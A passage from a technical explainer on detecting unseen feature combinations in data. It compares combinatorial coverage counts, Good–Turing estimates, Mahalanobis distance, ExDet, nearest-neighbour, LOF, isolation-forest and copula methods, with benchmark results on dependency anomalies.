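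Both directions count a combination once, however many inputs contain it, so a million bears and one echidna would give the same result as one bear and one echidna. Cody and colleagues compared two training sets of rotated digits that lacked 7.8% and 7.0% of the pairs in the new images. The missing pairs affected 1,337 of 30,000 images for one training set but only 232 for the other. To know how often the alarm will sound, an operator needs the number of affected inputs.

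### Choosing the order

With n features of v values each, there are C(n, t) · vᵗ possible combinations of order t, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t features from n. A single input contains C(n, t) of them, one for each choice. For 20 features with 5 values each:

| Order | Combinations in one input | Possible combinations | Average count with 1,000 training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
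| 2 | 190 | 4,750 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 142,500 | 8 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 3,028,125 | 1.6 |

A computer can easily store three million counters and look up 4,845 of them for each input. The limiting factor is the amount of training data. A table for six features has 15,625 cells, so 1,000 training rows leave at least 93% of them empty.

Coverage also falls as combinations get larger in tests that engineers write for critical systems. In one set of tests for spacecraft control software listed by NIST, the US standards institute, coverage is 94% for pairs, 83% for triples, 67% for quadruples and 54% for quintuples.

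Testers accept this because studies have found that most software faults arise from the interaction of two, three or four components (cited by Cody and Freeman, 2023, in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*). Katragadda and colleagues stop at order 6 for a similar reason. But this finding is about bugs in programs, and the relations in a set of medical records or images may involve more than a few features.

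A monitor that checks only pairs of features can miss a new combination of three. Suppose a corridor lamp has a switch at each end and is on only when the switches are in different positions. If 1 means "up" or "on" and the two switches are listed first, the normal states are 000, 011, 101 and 110. A monitor trained on these states then receives 111, with both switches up and the lamp on, perhaps because of a wiring fault. The triple is new, but each of its pairs appeared in training: both switches were up in 110, the first was up with the lamp on in 101, and the second was up with the lamp on in 011.

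The same construction works for any number of features. Suppose the training data contains every string of n zeros and ones with an even number of ones, once each. Any n − 1 digits then take every possible combination exactly once, because they determine the remaining digit. Smaller sets of digits also take every possible combination equally often. But the strings with an odd number of ones, which are half of all possible strings, never appear in training. With 20 features, a monitor that counts combinations of 19 would miss all 524,288 of these new strings.

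Barcodes come close to this extreme in practice. The last digit of a product number is a check digit calculated from all the others, so a single mistyped digit breaks a relation among 13 features. Learning that relation by counting would be impractical, so the scanner computes the checksum instead. This turns the relation into one new feature with one permitted value, just as subtracting the two thermometer readings did.

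### Unseen combinations in ordinary data

New patients from the same hospital will sometimes have combinations that did not occur in training, simply because the training sample was finite. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability of this. If N₁ combinations occurred exactly once among N records, then the chance that the next record has an unseen combination is roughly

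M₀ ≈ N₁ / N.

To see why, we can remove one training record at random and check whether its combination still occurs in the rest. It won't if the combination occurred only once, which is true of N₁ of the N records. A new record from the same source has almost the same chance, N₁/N, of having a combination that isn't in the training data.

The estimate is zero for the hospital's table, which has no cell with a count of one. If the table had finer bins and one such cell, the estimate would be 1/1,000, or 0.1%. A monitor with 20 features has 190 pair tables. If 0.1% of ordinary inputs have a pair that is unseen in any given table, an ordinary input contains 190 × 0.001 = 0.19 unseen pairs on average. The share of ordinary inputs with at least one unseen pair can therefore be as high as 19%. It would be 17% if unseen pairs occurred independently across tables, and could fall to 0.1% if the same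 few inputs accounted for all of them.

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% would require each of the 190 tables to miss no more than about 0.005% of ordinary cases. By the Good–Turing estimate, this means that for every 19,000 records, each table can have only one pair that appears just once. The same guarantee for triples would have to cover 1,140 tables, each with five times as many cells as a pair table. At the highest order, where all features are combined, about 44% of people in the travel surveys described earlier had no match.

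The estimate doesn't show which unseen combinations are likely, and it holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. It is also imprecise when N₁ is small, since one more or one fewer singleton can double it or reduce it to zero. Before deployment, a designer should also run the monitor on ordinary records left out of the tables and count the alarms.

### Reducing the false alarms

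Some combinations are missing only because their parts are rare. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain blood group, one in 1,000 has a certain diagnosis, and the two are unrelated, then 1,000 records would contain both together 0.001 times on average, so an empty cell is no surprise. But the expected number of children of 70 kg or more, calculated from the separate totals for age and weight, is 62, so an empty cell there is surprising.

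Two published measures use this comparison. Das and Schneider (2007), working on categorical records, divide the observed frequency of a combination by the product of the frequencies of its parts. A ratio near 1 is what independent parts would give, and a ratio near 0 indicates values that avoid each other. Aggarwal and Yu (2001) cut every feature into φ ranges with equal numbers of records, so that independence would put N/φᵗ records in each combination of order t. With f = 1/φ and n for the observed count, their *sparsity coefficient* is

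(n − N·fᵗ) / √(N·fᵗ·(1 − fᵗ)),

which is the difference between the observed and expected counts in units of the standard deviation. Large negative values mark combinations that are much emptier than expected. For the hospital's unequal bands, fᵗ can be replaced by the product of the two marginal shares:

| Patients | Observed | Expected | Ratio | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10, at least 70 kg | 0 | 62 | 0 | −8.1 |
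| Under 10, 30 to under 70 kg | 20 | 100 | 0.20 | −8.4 |
| 10–17, at least 70 kg | 10 | 37 | 0.27 | −4.5 |
| Adults, under 30 kg | 0 | 129 | 0 | −12.2 |

The coefficient for the 20 larger children, whose combination is familiar, is slightly more extreme than that for the unseen heavy child. The coefficient measures how strong the evidence is that age and weight are related, and a cell can provide strong evidence without being empty. The expected count is more useful to a monitor as a second condition, so that it raises an alarm only if the observed count is low and the expected count is high enough to make the low count informative. Under independence, a cell with an expected count of 5 is empty less than 1% of the time. With this condition, the monitor ignores new combinations of two rare values, some of which may be serious errors, and it still flags every severely malnourished adult.

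The same arithmetic limits how many features can usefully be counted together. With 1,000 rows and 20 features, each split into 5 equal ranges, an empty cell has a coefficient of −6.5 in a pair table, −2.8 in a triple table and −1.3 in a quadruple table. If the features were independent, about one quadruple cell in five would be empty by chance, so an unseen quadruple is hardly evidence of anything.

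*Smoothing* adds a small number, often 1, to every count before turning it into a probability. A combination that never occurred then has a low probability instead of zero, so the monitor can take logarithms and add up the scores from many tables. The designer can set the threshold on the total, so one unseen pair need not trigger an alarm. If each table independently showed an unseen pair for 0.1% of ordinary patients, requiring two unseen pairs would lower the false alarm rate from 17% to 1.6%. However, the tables are rarely independent. Each feature belongs to 19 pairs, so a single rare value can produce many unseen pairs. The monitor would then flag an ordinary patient with one rare value but miss a new combination that produces only one unseen pair.

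A designer can also reduce false alarms by counting fewer pairs. If each pair has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, ten well-chosen pairs give a total rate of at most 1%, compared with at most 19% for all 190. Coarser bins have a similar effect. With three bins per feature instead of five, the average cell in a pair table holds 111 of the 1,000 rows instead of 40. But wide bins group different cases together, which is why the hospital's table accepts a 4-year-old who weighs 35 kg.

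### Finding the gaps in advance

A list of every unseen combination is long and repetitive, because each unseen pair reappears inside many triples and quadruples. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish search for the smallest description of the gaps. They write a combination as a pattern in which X stands for "any value". With four yes-or-no features, the pattern X1X0 matches every row with a 1 in the second place and a 0 in the fourth. A pattern's *coverage* is its support count, the number of rows it matches. A pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below τ. An uncovered pattern is a *maximal uncovered pattern* if replacing any one of its fixed values with X makes it covered.

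One of their examples has the rows 010, 001, 000, 011 and 001, with τ = 1. Nine patterns are uncovered, including 1X0, 10X and 111, all because no row begins with 1. The only maximal uncovered pattern is 1XX. A monitor that stores only the maximal patterns flags the same inputs as one that stores all nine, and its alarm gives the simplest explanation.

The search can start with the most general patterns and stop wherever it reaches an uncovered one, since every more specific pattern is uncovered too. It can also start with complete records and add up their counts to get the counts for more general patterns. The fastest-pruning method in the paper moves to more specific patterns until it meets an uncovered one, climbs back up to the maximal uncovered pattern above it, and then skips everything more general or more specific than that pattern. Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can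 guarantee to list the maximal uncovered patterns in polynomial time, because there can be exponentially many. In the corridor lamp example, listing the maximal patterns is no shorter than listing the four faulty states, because each state is its own maximal pattern.

The longer version of *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) includes experiments on a dataset of 6,889 people from COMPAS, a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The dataset has four features: sex, age group, race and marital status. With a threshold of 10, each individual value is covered, but there are 65 maximal uncovered patterns (19 pairs, 23 triples and 23 quadruples). The four features allow 102 pairs, so nearly a fifth of all pairs occur fewer than 10 times. One of these rare pairs, "widowed and Hispanic", describes two people.

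The number of gaps rises quickly with more features and a stricter threshold. In 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 features, the search found several thousand maximal patterns at a threshold of 50. Most fixed five or six features, fewer than forty fixed two, and one fixed a single feature.

People still have to decide which gaps matter. Asudeh and colleagues ask an expert to write rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. Their rules for COMPAS also exclude anyone under 20 who is not single. Teenagers do occasionally marry, so a monitor built on that rule would classify correct records as impossible. Choosing the threshold also takes judgement. Asudeh and colleagues mention a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 examples per group and a recommendation of 20 to 50 for small subgroups in surveys.

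### Whether gaps in coverage anticipate errors

A model may correctly handle a combination it has never seen. Most research on combinatorial coverage in machine learning concerns whether models do so, and it began with a comparison of two whole datasets.

An image classifier trained to recognise aircraft in about 22,000 images from Southern California was significantly less accurate on about 10,000 images from Northern California, according to *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), a presentation from SERC, a US systems engineering research centre. A classifier trained on the northern images showed no drop on the southern ones. SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* points out that this seems backwards, because the model trained on the larger set transferred worse. Coverage may explain the result. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using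 Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a 2024 set of slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman with the same title as the earlier paper, reports that the northern images covered 98% of the combinations in the southern ones, while the southern images covered only 88% of those in the northern ones. However, this explanation came after the result, and with only two directions to choose from, a measure with no predictive value would have picked the direction in which accuracy dropped half the time.

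Cody and colleagues tested the idea on individual images. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. Each image had four features: the digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is (in four bins), and which of 25 regions the image falls into when a second network, an autoencoder, compresses it to a few numbers. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of feature values was missing from the upright images.

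| Rotation | Uncovered images, of 10,000 | Accuracy on uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 81% | 96% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 18% | 49% |
| 90° | 3,152 | 9% | 21% |

The network was less accurate on the uncovered images at every angle, but it made most of its errors on covered images, whose pairs were all familiar. The uncovered images accounted for about 7% of its mistakes at 15 degrees and about 35% at 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, it also misread four out of five covered images. None of the four features describes rotation directly, so pairs of them capture only part of what changed.

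The result is hard to transfer to a monitor for two reasons. First, the correct digit is one of the four features and appears in three of the six pairs, but the correct answer is not available to a monitor in use. Second, if no upright digit fell into a region, every image in that region counts as uncovered because the region itself is new, even if the image has no new combination of familiar values. The study does not separate these two kinds of novelty. When Cody and colleagues left out the region feature, the correlation between coverage and errors disappeared.

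The whole-dataset measure is also harder to use because only one version of it tracks the errors. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%, while the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 4% to 28%. This second share can't be used on one input at a time, because any single input lacks almost all the training pairs.

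Cody and colleagues also found that a network trained on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees did better on images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees than one trained at 15 degrees alone. They attribute this to better coverage. But the first network also had 12,000 training images instead of 9,000, and some of them were rotated by 30 degrees, one of the test angles. The published accuracies combine all three test angles, so they do not show how much of the first network's advantage comes from having trained on one of them.

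The rotated digits were partly a reply to critics. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Z. Li, Ma, Xu and Cao examined coverage of the values that neurons take inside a network. They argued that nearly all possible combinations of these values come from adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, and that natural inputs account for a tiny part of the space. High coverage would then be weak evidence of how a network behaves in ordinary use. Cody and colleagues also quote them as finding no correlation, in their first experiments, between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified inputs.

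Cody and colleagues answer the first objection by comparing two sets of natural data, which removes the huge space of artificial combinations from the formula. Their answer to the second objection is weaker. They show a correlation for four hand-picked features of the data, one of which is the correct label. The critics had measured neurons instead, so both findings can be true.

Cody and Freeman extended the work to six public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice grains and breast cancer. They cut each continuous feature into five bins and trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the rows. They split the remaining rows into correctly and wrongly classified groups, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. They reasoned that the larger the difference between the two shares, the better coverage predicts errors. They repeated this for pairs, triples and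 quadruples, and again after *metric learning*, which transforms the features so that rows of different classes lie further apart.

At least one form of metric learning increased the difference in 10 of 18 combinations of dataset and order. It had no significant effect in 5 and reduced the difference in 3, all of them on the rice data. Cody and Freeman also report that nearly every classifier showed some difference even without the transformation.

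The two groups differ in size, however, and a small group cannot contain many combinations. The cancer dataset has 569 rows, so each test set has about 114. A classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 9 of them wrong. Nine rows can fill at most 9 of the 25 cells in a pair table, so most training combinations will be missing from that group whatever caused the errors. Group size would also explain why the difference was larger for more accurate classifiers, and why it was near zero on the yeast data for the decision tree, which was right 48% of the time and so produced two groups of almost equal size. The metric-learning methods also used the labels of the test rows, which a monitor would not have. Comparing groups of equal size, with transformations learned from training rows only, would be a fairer test.

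Experiments that remove a combination from training give clearer evidence. In the longer version of their paper, Asudeh and colleagues trained a decision tree on the COMPAS data, leaving out all Hispanic women but keeping Hispanic men and other women. The tree was correct for fewer than half of 20 Hispanic women held out for testing, against 76% for people overall. Accuracy for Hispanic women improved as the researchers added 20, 40, 60 and 80 to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

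Asudeh and colleagues repeated the removal for two other groups. Accuracy was 39% for women in the category "other races" and 59% for men in that category. A monitor that counts pairs would treat both gaps the same, despite the 20-point difference in accuracy. They suggest that the men resembled the rest of the data more closely. The test of Hispanic women included only 20 people, so each person changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the exact figures deserve little weight.

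Lanus, Lee and Freeman used a similar design with satellite images of aircraft. As Lanus and Freeman describe it, the method trains a new model from scratch for each excluded combination, keeping the training set size and all other settings the same. Every model is then tested on images with and without the excluded combination. The slides give p-values for the effects of five image properties on the results. For precision, the share of detections that are correct, the p-values were 0.0002 for biome, 0.003 for hour of day and 0.03 for image resolution. Season (0.15) and camera angle (0.64) had no clear effect. For recall, the p-value for season was 0.04, and camera angle again had no clear effect.

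These results give a designer a reason to count some combinations and ignore others. Raising alarms for new camera angles would add false alarms and catch few errors. The slides contain 15 such comparisons, so one or two p-values just below 0.05 could occur by chance, but the results for biome and hour of day would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Including a combination in the training data may not be enough for a model to learn it. A software fault appears as soon as one test contains the combination that triggers it, whereas a model learns from repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often combinations occur in training data and made some more frequent than others. In this pilot study, which used one public dataset and several classical learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it.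 Standard measures of feature importance did not predict which would happen, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. A low support count is thus a reason to check the model's output, but the output may still be correct. Later experiments on image models use the frequency of pairs to predict accuracy.

None of these studies measured the recall and false alarm rate of a coverage alarm on individual inputs in deployment. Lanus and Freeman propose monitoring after deployment as an application.

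### Features need names and bins

Counting combinations requires a list of features that each have a limited number of values. Hospital records come with such a list, but an image is a grid of pixels, and counting pixel combinations would be meaningless. For images, Lanus and Freeman suggest using metadata instead, such as the time of day or the type of landscape. The monitor can then detect only new combinations of features recorded in the metadata.

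The slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman mention the well-known example of a classifier that was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to recognise snow. Its training data lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns. If nobody records whether a picture contains snow, no table of pairs can show that gap. Even if someone does, the monitor also needs the correct label, "husky", which is what the classifier is supposed to determine. If the monitor uses the classifier's own answer, then when the classifier mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf, the monitor looks up "wolf, snow", one of the most common pairs in training, and raises no alarm. A separate program that names the objects in an image could supply the missing features, but its mistakes would cause false or missed alarms.

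Numerical features need bins, and the edges of the bins can separate patients who are nearly alike. In the hospital's table, a 9-year-old who weighs 69.9 kg belongs to a group with 20 training records, while one who weighs 70.1 kg belongs to a group with none. Bins also group patients who are very different, such as a child of 3 kg and one of 29 kg. Moving the edges only moves the problem to other patients. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) addresses numerical features directly. A natural way to avoid bins is to count the training records within a certain distance of the input, so that a 70.1 kg child and a 69.9 kg child have nearly the same neighbours.

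## Distance and density scores on tabular data

Detectors that use distances or densities don't need bins. They use all features together and score an input by how far it is from the training records, or by how sparse those records are around it. The choice of distance measure determines whether a detector catches the 4-year-old who weighs 80 kg, and the best-known measure misses that record.

### Distance adjusted for correlation

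The *Mahalanobis distance* runs from the training mean μ to an input x, in units that allow for how the features vary together. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance is

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two features in units of their standard deviations, z₁ and z₂, with correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

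Suppose two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both lie two standard deviations from the mean on each feature, so a z-score monitor treats them alike. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2 and (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99% of ordinary points have a squared distance below 9.2. A monitor with that cut-off accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2).

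This generalizes the thermometer remedy. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference z₁ − z₂ has a variance of only 0.2, while the sum has a variance of 3.8. The point (2, −2) has a difference of 4, so its squared difference divided by the variance is 4²/0.2 = 80. Inverting the covariance matrix finds such low-variance weighted sums without an engineer having to think of them in advance.

But the heavy 4-year-old passes, because weight rises steeply with age in childhood and then levels off, and a single correlation averages over both parts of the curve. A correlation of 0.5 roughly fits the invented hospital's table. With z-scores of −1.3 for age and 0.9 for weight, the child's squared distance is 4.9, far below the cut-off. A 90-year-old of average weight scores 6.0, so a threshold low enough to catch the child would also flag many ordinary old people.

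Mahalanobis distance can miss a new combination when the training data form clusters. Suppose there are four equal clusters centred on (−5, 0), (5, 0), (0, −5) and (0, 5). Zero is a common value of both features, but the pair (0, 0) never occurs. That pair is the mean of the data, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero and no threshold can catch it.

Small training sets also make the covariance estimate unreliable. Twenty features have 210 variances and covariances, and with 20 or fewer records the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. With 50 records from a normal distribution, an ordinary new input has an average squared distance of about 36 instead of 20. More than a third of ordinary inputs exceed the theoretical 99% cut-off of 37.6. Setting the cut-off on held-out records restores the intended false alarm rate, but the higher cut-off misses more broken relations.

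### New values and new combinations in ecology

Ecologists use the Mahalanobis distance to distinguish values outside a variable's sampled range from new combinations of values within those ranges. They fit models that predict where a species can live from variables such as temperature and rainfall, then apply them to other regions or future climates. *Predicting to new environments* (2012) warned that people tend to overlook new combinations of in-range values. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, likewise found that most methods for identifying extrapolation focus on the range of each variable separately. Their tool, ExDet, scores the two kinds of novelty in turn.

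The first score, NT1, measures how far a data point's variables fall outside their training ranges. For each variable outside its range, the distance beyond the nearest limit is divided by the width of the range. NT1 is the negative of the sum of these values, so it is 0 when every variable is within its range. If the training data covers ages 0 to 90 years and weights 3 to 130 kg, a 97-year-old who weighs 150 kg has an NT1 of −7/90 − 20/127 ≈ −0.24.

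If every value is within range, the tool computes

NT2 = d²(x) / (largest d² among the training records).

An NT2 above 1 indicates a new combination. If the largest squared distance in training is 16, the point (2, −2) from the earlier example has an NT2 of 80/16 = 5, while (2, 2) has 0.26. *ExDet*, Bouchet's implementation in R, returns a single number that is negative for a new value, between 0 and 1 for familiar conditions, and above 1 for a new combination.

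The version for the free mapping program GRASS, *r.exdet*, also reports the most influential variable. For a new combination, this is the variable whose removal reduces the Mahalanobis distance by the largest percentage. Removing either feature from (2, −2) leaves a squared distance of 4, so the two are tied. The point breaks the usual relation between the features, but the distance gives no evidence about which value is wrong. The example in the GRASS manual compares four climate variables in South Africa with the same variables in Australia.

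NT2 has the same weaknesses as the Mahalanobis distance. The heavy 4-year-old would have an NT2 below 1, because an ordinary 90-year-old lies farther from the mean. A single corrupt training record can also raise the denominator and hide real novelties. An NT2 above 1 doesn't show that the species model fails, either. *A closer look at novel climates* (Mahony, Cannon and colleagues, 2017) describes biologically informed novelty detection as still elusive for many modelling algorithms.

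### Nearest neighbours and local density

A *k-nearest-neighbour* (kNN) detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training record. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data, so it works better on curves and clusters. In the four-cluster example, (0, 0) lies about 5 units from the nearest cluster centre, whereas most ordinary points have much closer neighbours. The detector also catches the faulty corridor lamp that pair counts missed. The state with both switches up and the lamp on differs from every normal state in at least one position, while each normal state has exact copies in the training data.

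A kNN detector can flag a new combination only if it has enough training records along the ordinary pattern and the features are scaled so that a record that breaks the pattern lies far from them. The hospital's standard deviations are 25 years for age and 26 kg for weight, so ten years count about as much as 10 kg. On that scale, the heavy 4-year-old is only 0.4 units from a 14-year-old of the same weight. An adult of 130 kg may be just as far from his nearest neighbours. Ten years change a young child's body much more than an adult's, and rescaling age to reflect this would move the 4-year-old farther from the 14-year-old.

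The *local outlier factor* (LOF) compares how crowded the training data are around the input with how crowded they are around its neighbours:

LOF(x) ≈ average density around the neighbours of x / density around x.

An LOF near 1 is ordinary. Suppose two thermometers agree closely in cold water and less closely in hot water, so that cold readings typically lie 0.02 degrees from their neighbours and hot readings 0.5 degrees. A cold reading that lies 0.5 degrees from its neighbours has the same kNN score as an ordinary hot reading, but its LOF is about 25. LOF therefore suits relations that are tight in some places and loose in others. It adds less for the heavy 4-year-old, because the nearest records, those of the ten heavy teenagers, are also far apart from one another.

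### Isolation forests

An *isolation forest* builds many trees, each from a small random sample of the training records, usually 256. Each node of a tree cuts the records at a random value of a random feature. The fewer cuts it takes to separate an input from the rest, the higher the input's score. With samples of 256, a standard tree makes at most eight cuts along any branch.

A cut on age alone leaves the heavy 4-year-old among other children, and a cut on weight alone leaves the child among heavy adults. A path must therefore cut on both features to separate the record from both groups. If each path chooses a feature at random eight times, 68% of paths will include both age and weight when there are five features. With 20 features, only 10% will, and many of those cuts will be at values that don't help isolate the record.

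Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as an Algorithmist*, gave a language model descriptions of detectors and had it write programs that generate anomalies the detectors would struggle to catch. According to the model's output, the isolation forest's core weakness is that it cuts along one feature at a time. Using the generated records as training examples of anomalies improved common detectors in tests on 36 datasets.

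### Density models and copulas

A density model estimates how probable each whole record is. Many build the joint density one feature at a time:

p(x₁, …, x_d) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

For the heavy child, the first factor is the density of age four, which is ordinary. The second is the density of 80 kg among four-year-olds, which should be close to zero. The model needs enough data to learn the second factor, and it must not memorise the training records.

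Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation*, show that memorising training records can make a density model worse at detecting anomalies. They drew normal records from three clusters centred on (0, 0), (−5, −5) and (5, 5), and anomalies from clusters centred on (−5, 5) and (5, −5). The anomalous centres combine values that appear in the normal centres, but not together. A neural density model trained on 150 normal records reached an AUROC of 79.8%, because it gave high density only to small areas around the training points. Adding a penalty on the variance of the log density across normal records made the estimate smoother and raised the AUROC to 98.3%.

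A plain covariance matrix would also do well here. The three normal clusters lie along a line, so the anomalous centres have a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 50. The experiment shows that smoothing helps, but these data don't require a neural network.

Le Lan and Dinh, cited by Rozner and colleagues, argue that likelihood scores are unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution records even with a perfect density model. One reason is that a density depends on the units and coordinates of the features. For example, replacing weight with its logarithm changes the records' densities and can change how the records rank by density.

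Copulas isolate the part of the density that concerns combinations. Sklar's theorem implies that the joint density of continuous features is the product of their separate densities and a copula density c. This means c is the joint density divided by what it would be if the features were independent, the continuous version of the ratio of observed to expected counts. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, c is about 15 at (2, 2) and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ at (2, −2). A monitor that scores only c ignores how rare each value is on its own.

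Estimating c is hard with many features. A *vine copula* builds c from two-feature copulas, and the computation grows with the square of the number of features. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) left out datasets with 53 and 166 features to keep the running time reasonable.

### Predicting each feature from the rest

Another approach is to train a model to predict each feature from the others and flag inputs where a prediction is far off. In the two-feature example, the best prediction of z₂ is 0.9 × z₁, and its error has a standard deviation of √0.19 ≈ 0.44. At (2, −2), the prediction is 1.8 and the actual value is −2, an error of 8.7 standard deviations. At (2, 2), the error is only 0.5 standard deviations.

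The method can follow curved relations if the predictor can. For a four-year-old, a good model predicts a weight of about 16 kg with a small margin of error, so a recorded 80 kg stands out. The margin matters as much as the prediction, because age is a poor predictor of weight in adults, and a monitor that used the same margin for them as for small children would constantly raise false alarms.

*uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its score. It compresses the features into a smaller set and then predicts them with TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables that takes example records as part of its input. This avoids training a new predictor for each dataset. In tests that removed parts of the method, the pretrained predictor accounted for much of its performance, and including the uncertainty helped most when the normal data were varied.

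*XION* (2026) applies the idea to network traffic. It first measures how well features predict one another in harmless traffic, because breaking a relation means little if the relation hardly holds there. It then compares violations of the learned relations with isolation forest scores over time. It sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on harmless traffic, which by construction flags about a tenth of that traffic. The aim was to test whether violations are a useful signal, so the study did not tune for the best detection rate.

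### A controlled test of broken relations

Benchmarks usually take a labeled dataset and treat one class as the outliers. Those outliers may differ from normal records in several ways, so we can learn little from the results about how well detectors catch new combinations. Steinbuss and Böhm designed a test that changes only the relations between features. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses this test in a larger comparison of detectors.

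The procedure starts with the normal records of a real dataset and discards the labeled outliers. It estimates each feature's distribution separately, fits a vine copula to the dependencies between features, and draws artificial normal records from the full model. To generate *dependency anomalies*, it samples each feature independently from the same estimated distributions, without the copula. The anomalies therefore have the same marginal distributions as the normal records.

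Of the 14 detectors that use no labels, kNN had the best average rank on these anomalies, followed by LOF. Han and colleagues also tested methods that learn from labeled anomalies, and most of them did worse than kNN. They suggest that a partial set of labeled anomalies doesn't cover all the forms an anomaly can take. A relation can break in many ways, and a classifier may learn little about some of them from examples of others.

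Steinbuss and Böhm had found LOF best at detecting new combinations in a smaller comparison, which also included isolation forests, a weighted form of kNN and a density estimate. LOF did better with 5 neighbours than with 100. But with 5 neighbours it was the worst of all on *global* outliers, which they drew uniformly from the whole range of the data. On the real labeled outliers, isolation forests and weighted kNN did well. Someone who chooses a detector by its results on ordinary benchmarks could therefore reject the one that is best at finding new combinations.

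*Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues, 2026) reran the test on 46 datasets with 13 existing detectors and a new one, MSDE. MSDE repeatedly moves each record towards the weighted average of its neighbours and scores it by the total distance it moves. The table shows results with default settings, averaged over the datasets and three random seeds. The *precision–recall area* is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall. Random ranking would give an area about equal to the share of anomalies in the data.

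| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, dependency | Precision–recall area, dependency | AUROC, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | Distance to neighbours | 89.5% | 56.7% | 99.9% |
| SOD | Deviation on features where neighbours agree | 89.3% | 54.2% | 98.9% |
| COF | Chains of neighbours | 88.6% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| LOF | Density relative to neighbours | 87.9% | 56.9% | 91.6% |
| CBLOF | Distance to large clusters | 83.7% | 37.6% | 99.7% |
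| MSDE | Movement towards dense areas | 83.4% | 39.0% | 99.8% |
| Isolation forest | Random cuts | 78.2% | 25.1% | 99.7% |
| DAGMM | Neural network and Gaussian mixture | 65.2% | 21.1% | 91.3% |
| LODA | Histograms of random weighted sums | 64.9% | 17.2% | 97.9% |
| PCA | Main directions of variation | 62.6% | 16.9% | 99.3% |
| OCSVM | Boundary around the data | 62.4% | 16.3% | 98.7% |
| COPOD | Tails of single features | 60.8% | 14.9% | 99.1% |
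| HBOS | Histograms of single features | 60.0% | 14.7% | 99.3% |
| ECOD | Tails of single features | 59.7% | 14.7% | 99.0% |

The three per-feature detectors come last on dependency anomalies, about 30 percentage points behind the neighbour methods. All three reach at least 99% on global anomalies, so they would have looked excellent in an evaluation limited to that type. The order of the top four detectors means little because their averages differ by less than 2 points, while the standard deviation of each detector's results is about 12 points.

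HBOS scores 60% rather than 50%, even though the anomalies have the same marginal distributions as the normal records. Breaking the relations between features does not change the average of a summed score, but it does change the spread. If rare values tend to occur together in normal data, a few normal records have very high scores and most have low ones. Drawing each feature independently spreads the rare values more evenly, so a typical anomaly scores slightly higher than a typical normal record. This probably explains part of the difference from 50%, but it would not help an operator much, because the highest scores can still belong to normal records.

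Detectors that use several features together can also miss new combinations. LODA builds histograms of random weighted sums of the features, but a small random selection can easily miss the sums that would reveal a broken relation. PCA and OCSVM use all features at once, but with their default settings they beat the per-feature detectors by only a few points.

MSDE had the highest average AUROC across the four kinds of anomaly that Kar and colleagues tested, though its lead over kNN was not statistically significant. On dependency anomalies it came sixth, with a precision–recall area of 39.0%, compared with 95.8% on global anomalies. When Kar and colleagues tuned it for dependency anomalies, they reduced the number of neighbours from the default 100 to 13, and the AUROC rose from 83.4% to 88.0%. This fits the earlier finding that LOF works best with few neighbours, since a wide neighbourhood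 can blur a narrow relation. Such tuning needs known anomalies, which an operator may not have.

### How hard the test is

Values drawn independently sometimes form an ordinary combination. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, about 65% of independently drawn pairs have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 9.2, even when the monitor uses the true covariance matrix. Ranking pairs by the absolute difference between their values, which provides most of the evidence, gives an AUROC of about 80%. Detection can be easier with more features because independent draws can break more of the relationships between them. If the features are already nearly independent, the independently drawn records hardly differ from ordinary ones and no detector can find them.

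Steinbuss and Böhm deal with this by computing an ideal score. Since they generate both kinds of record, they know both densities and can calculate

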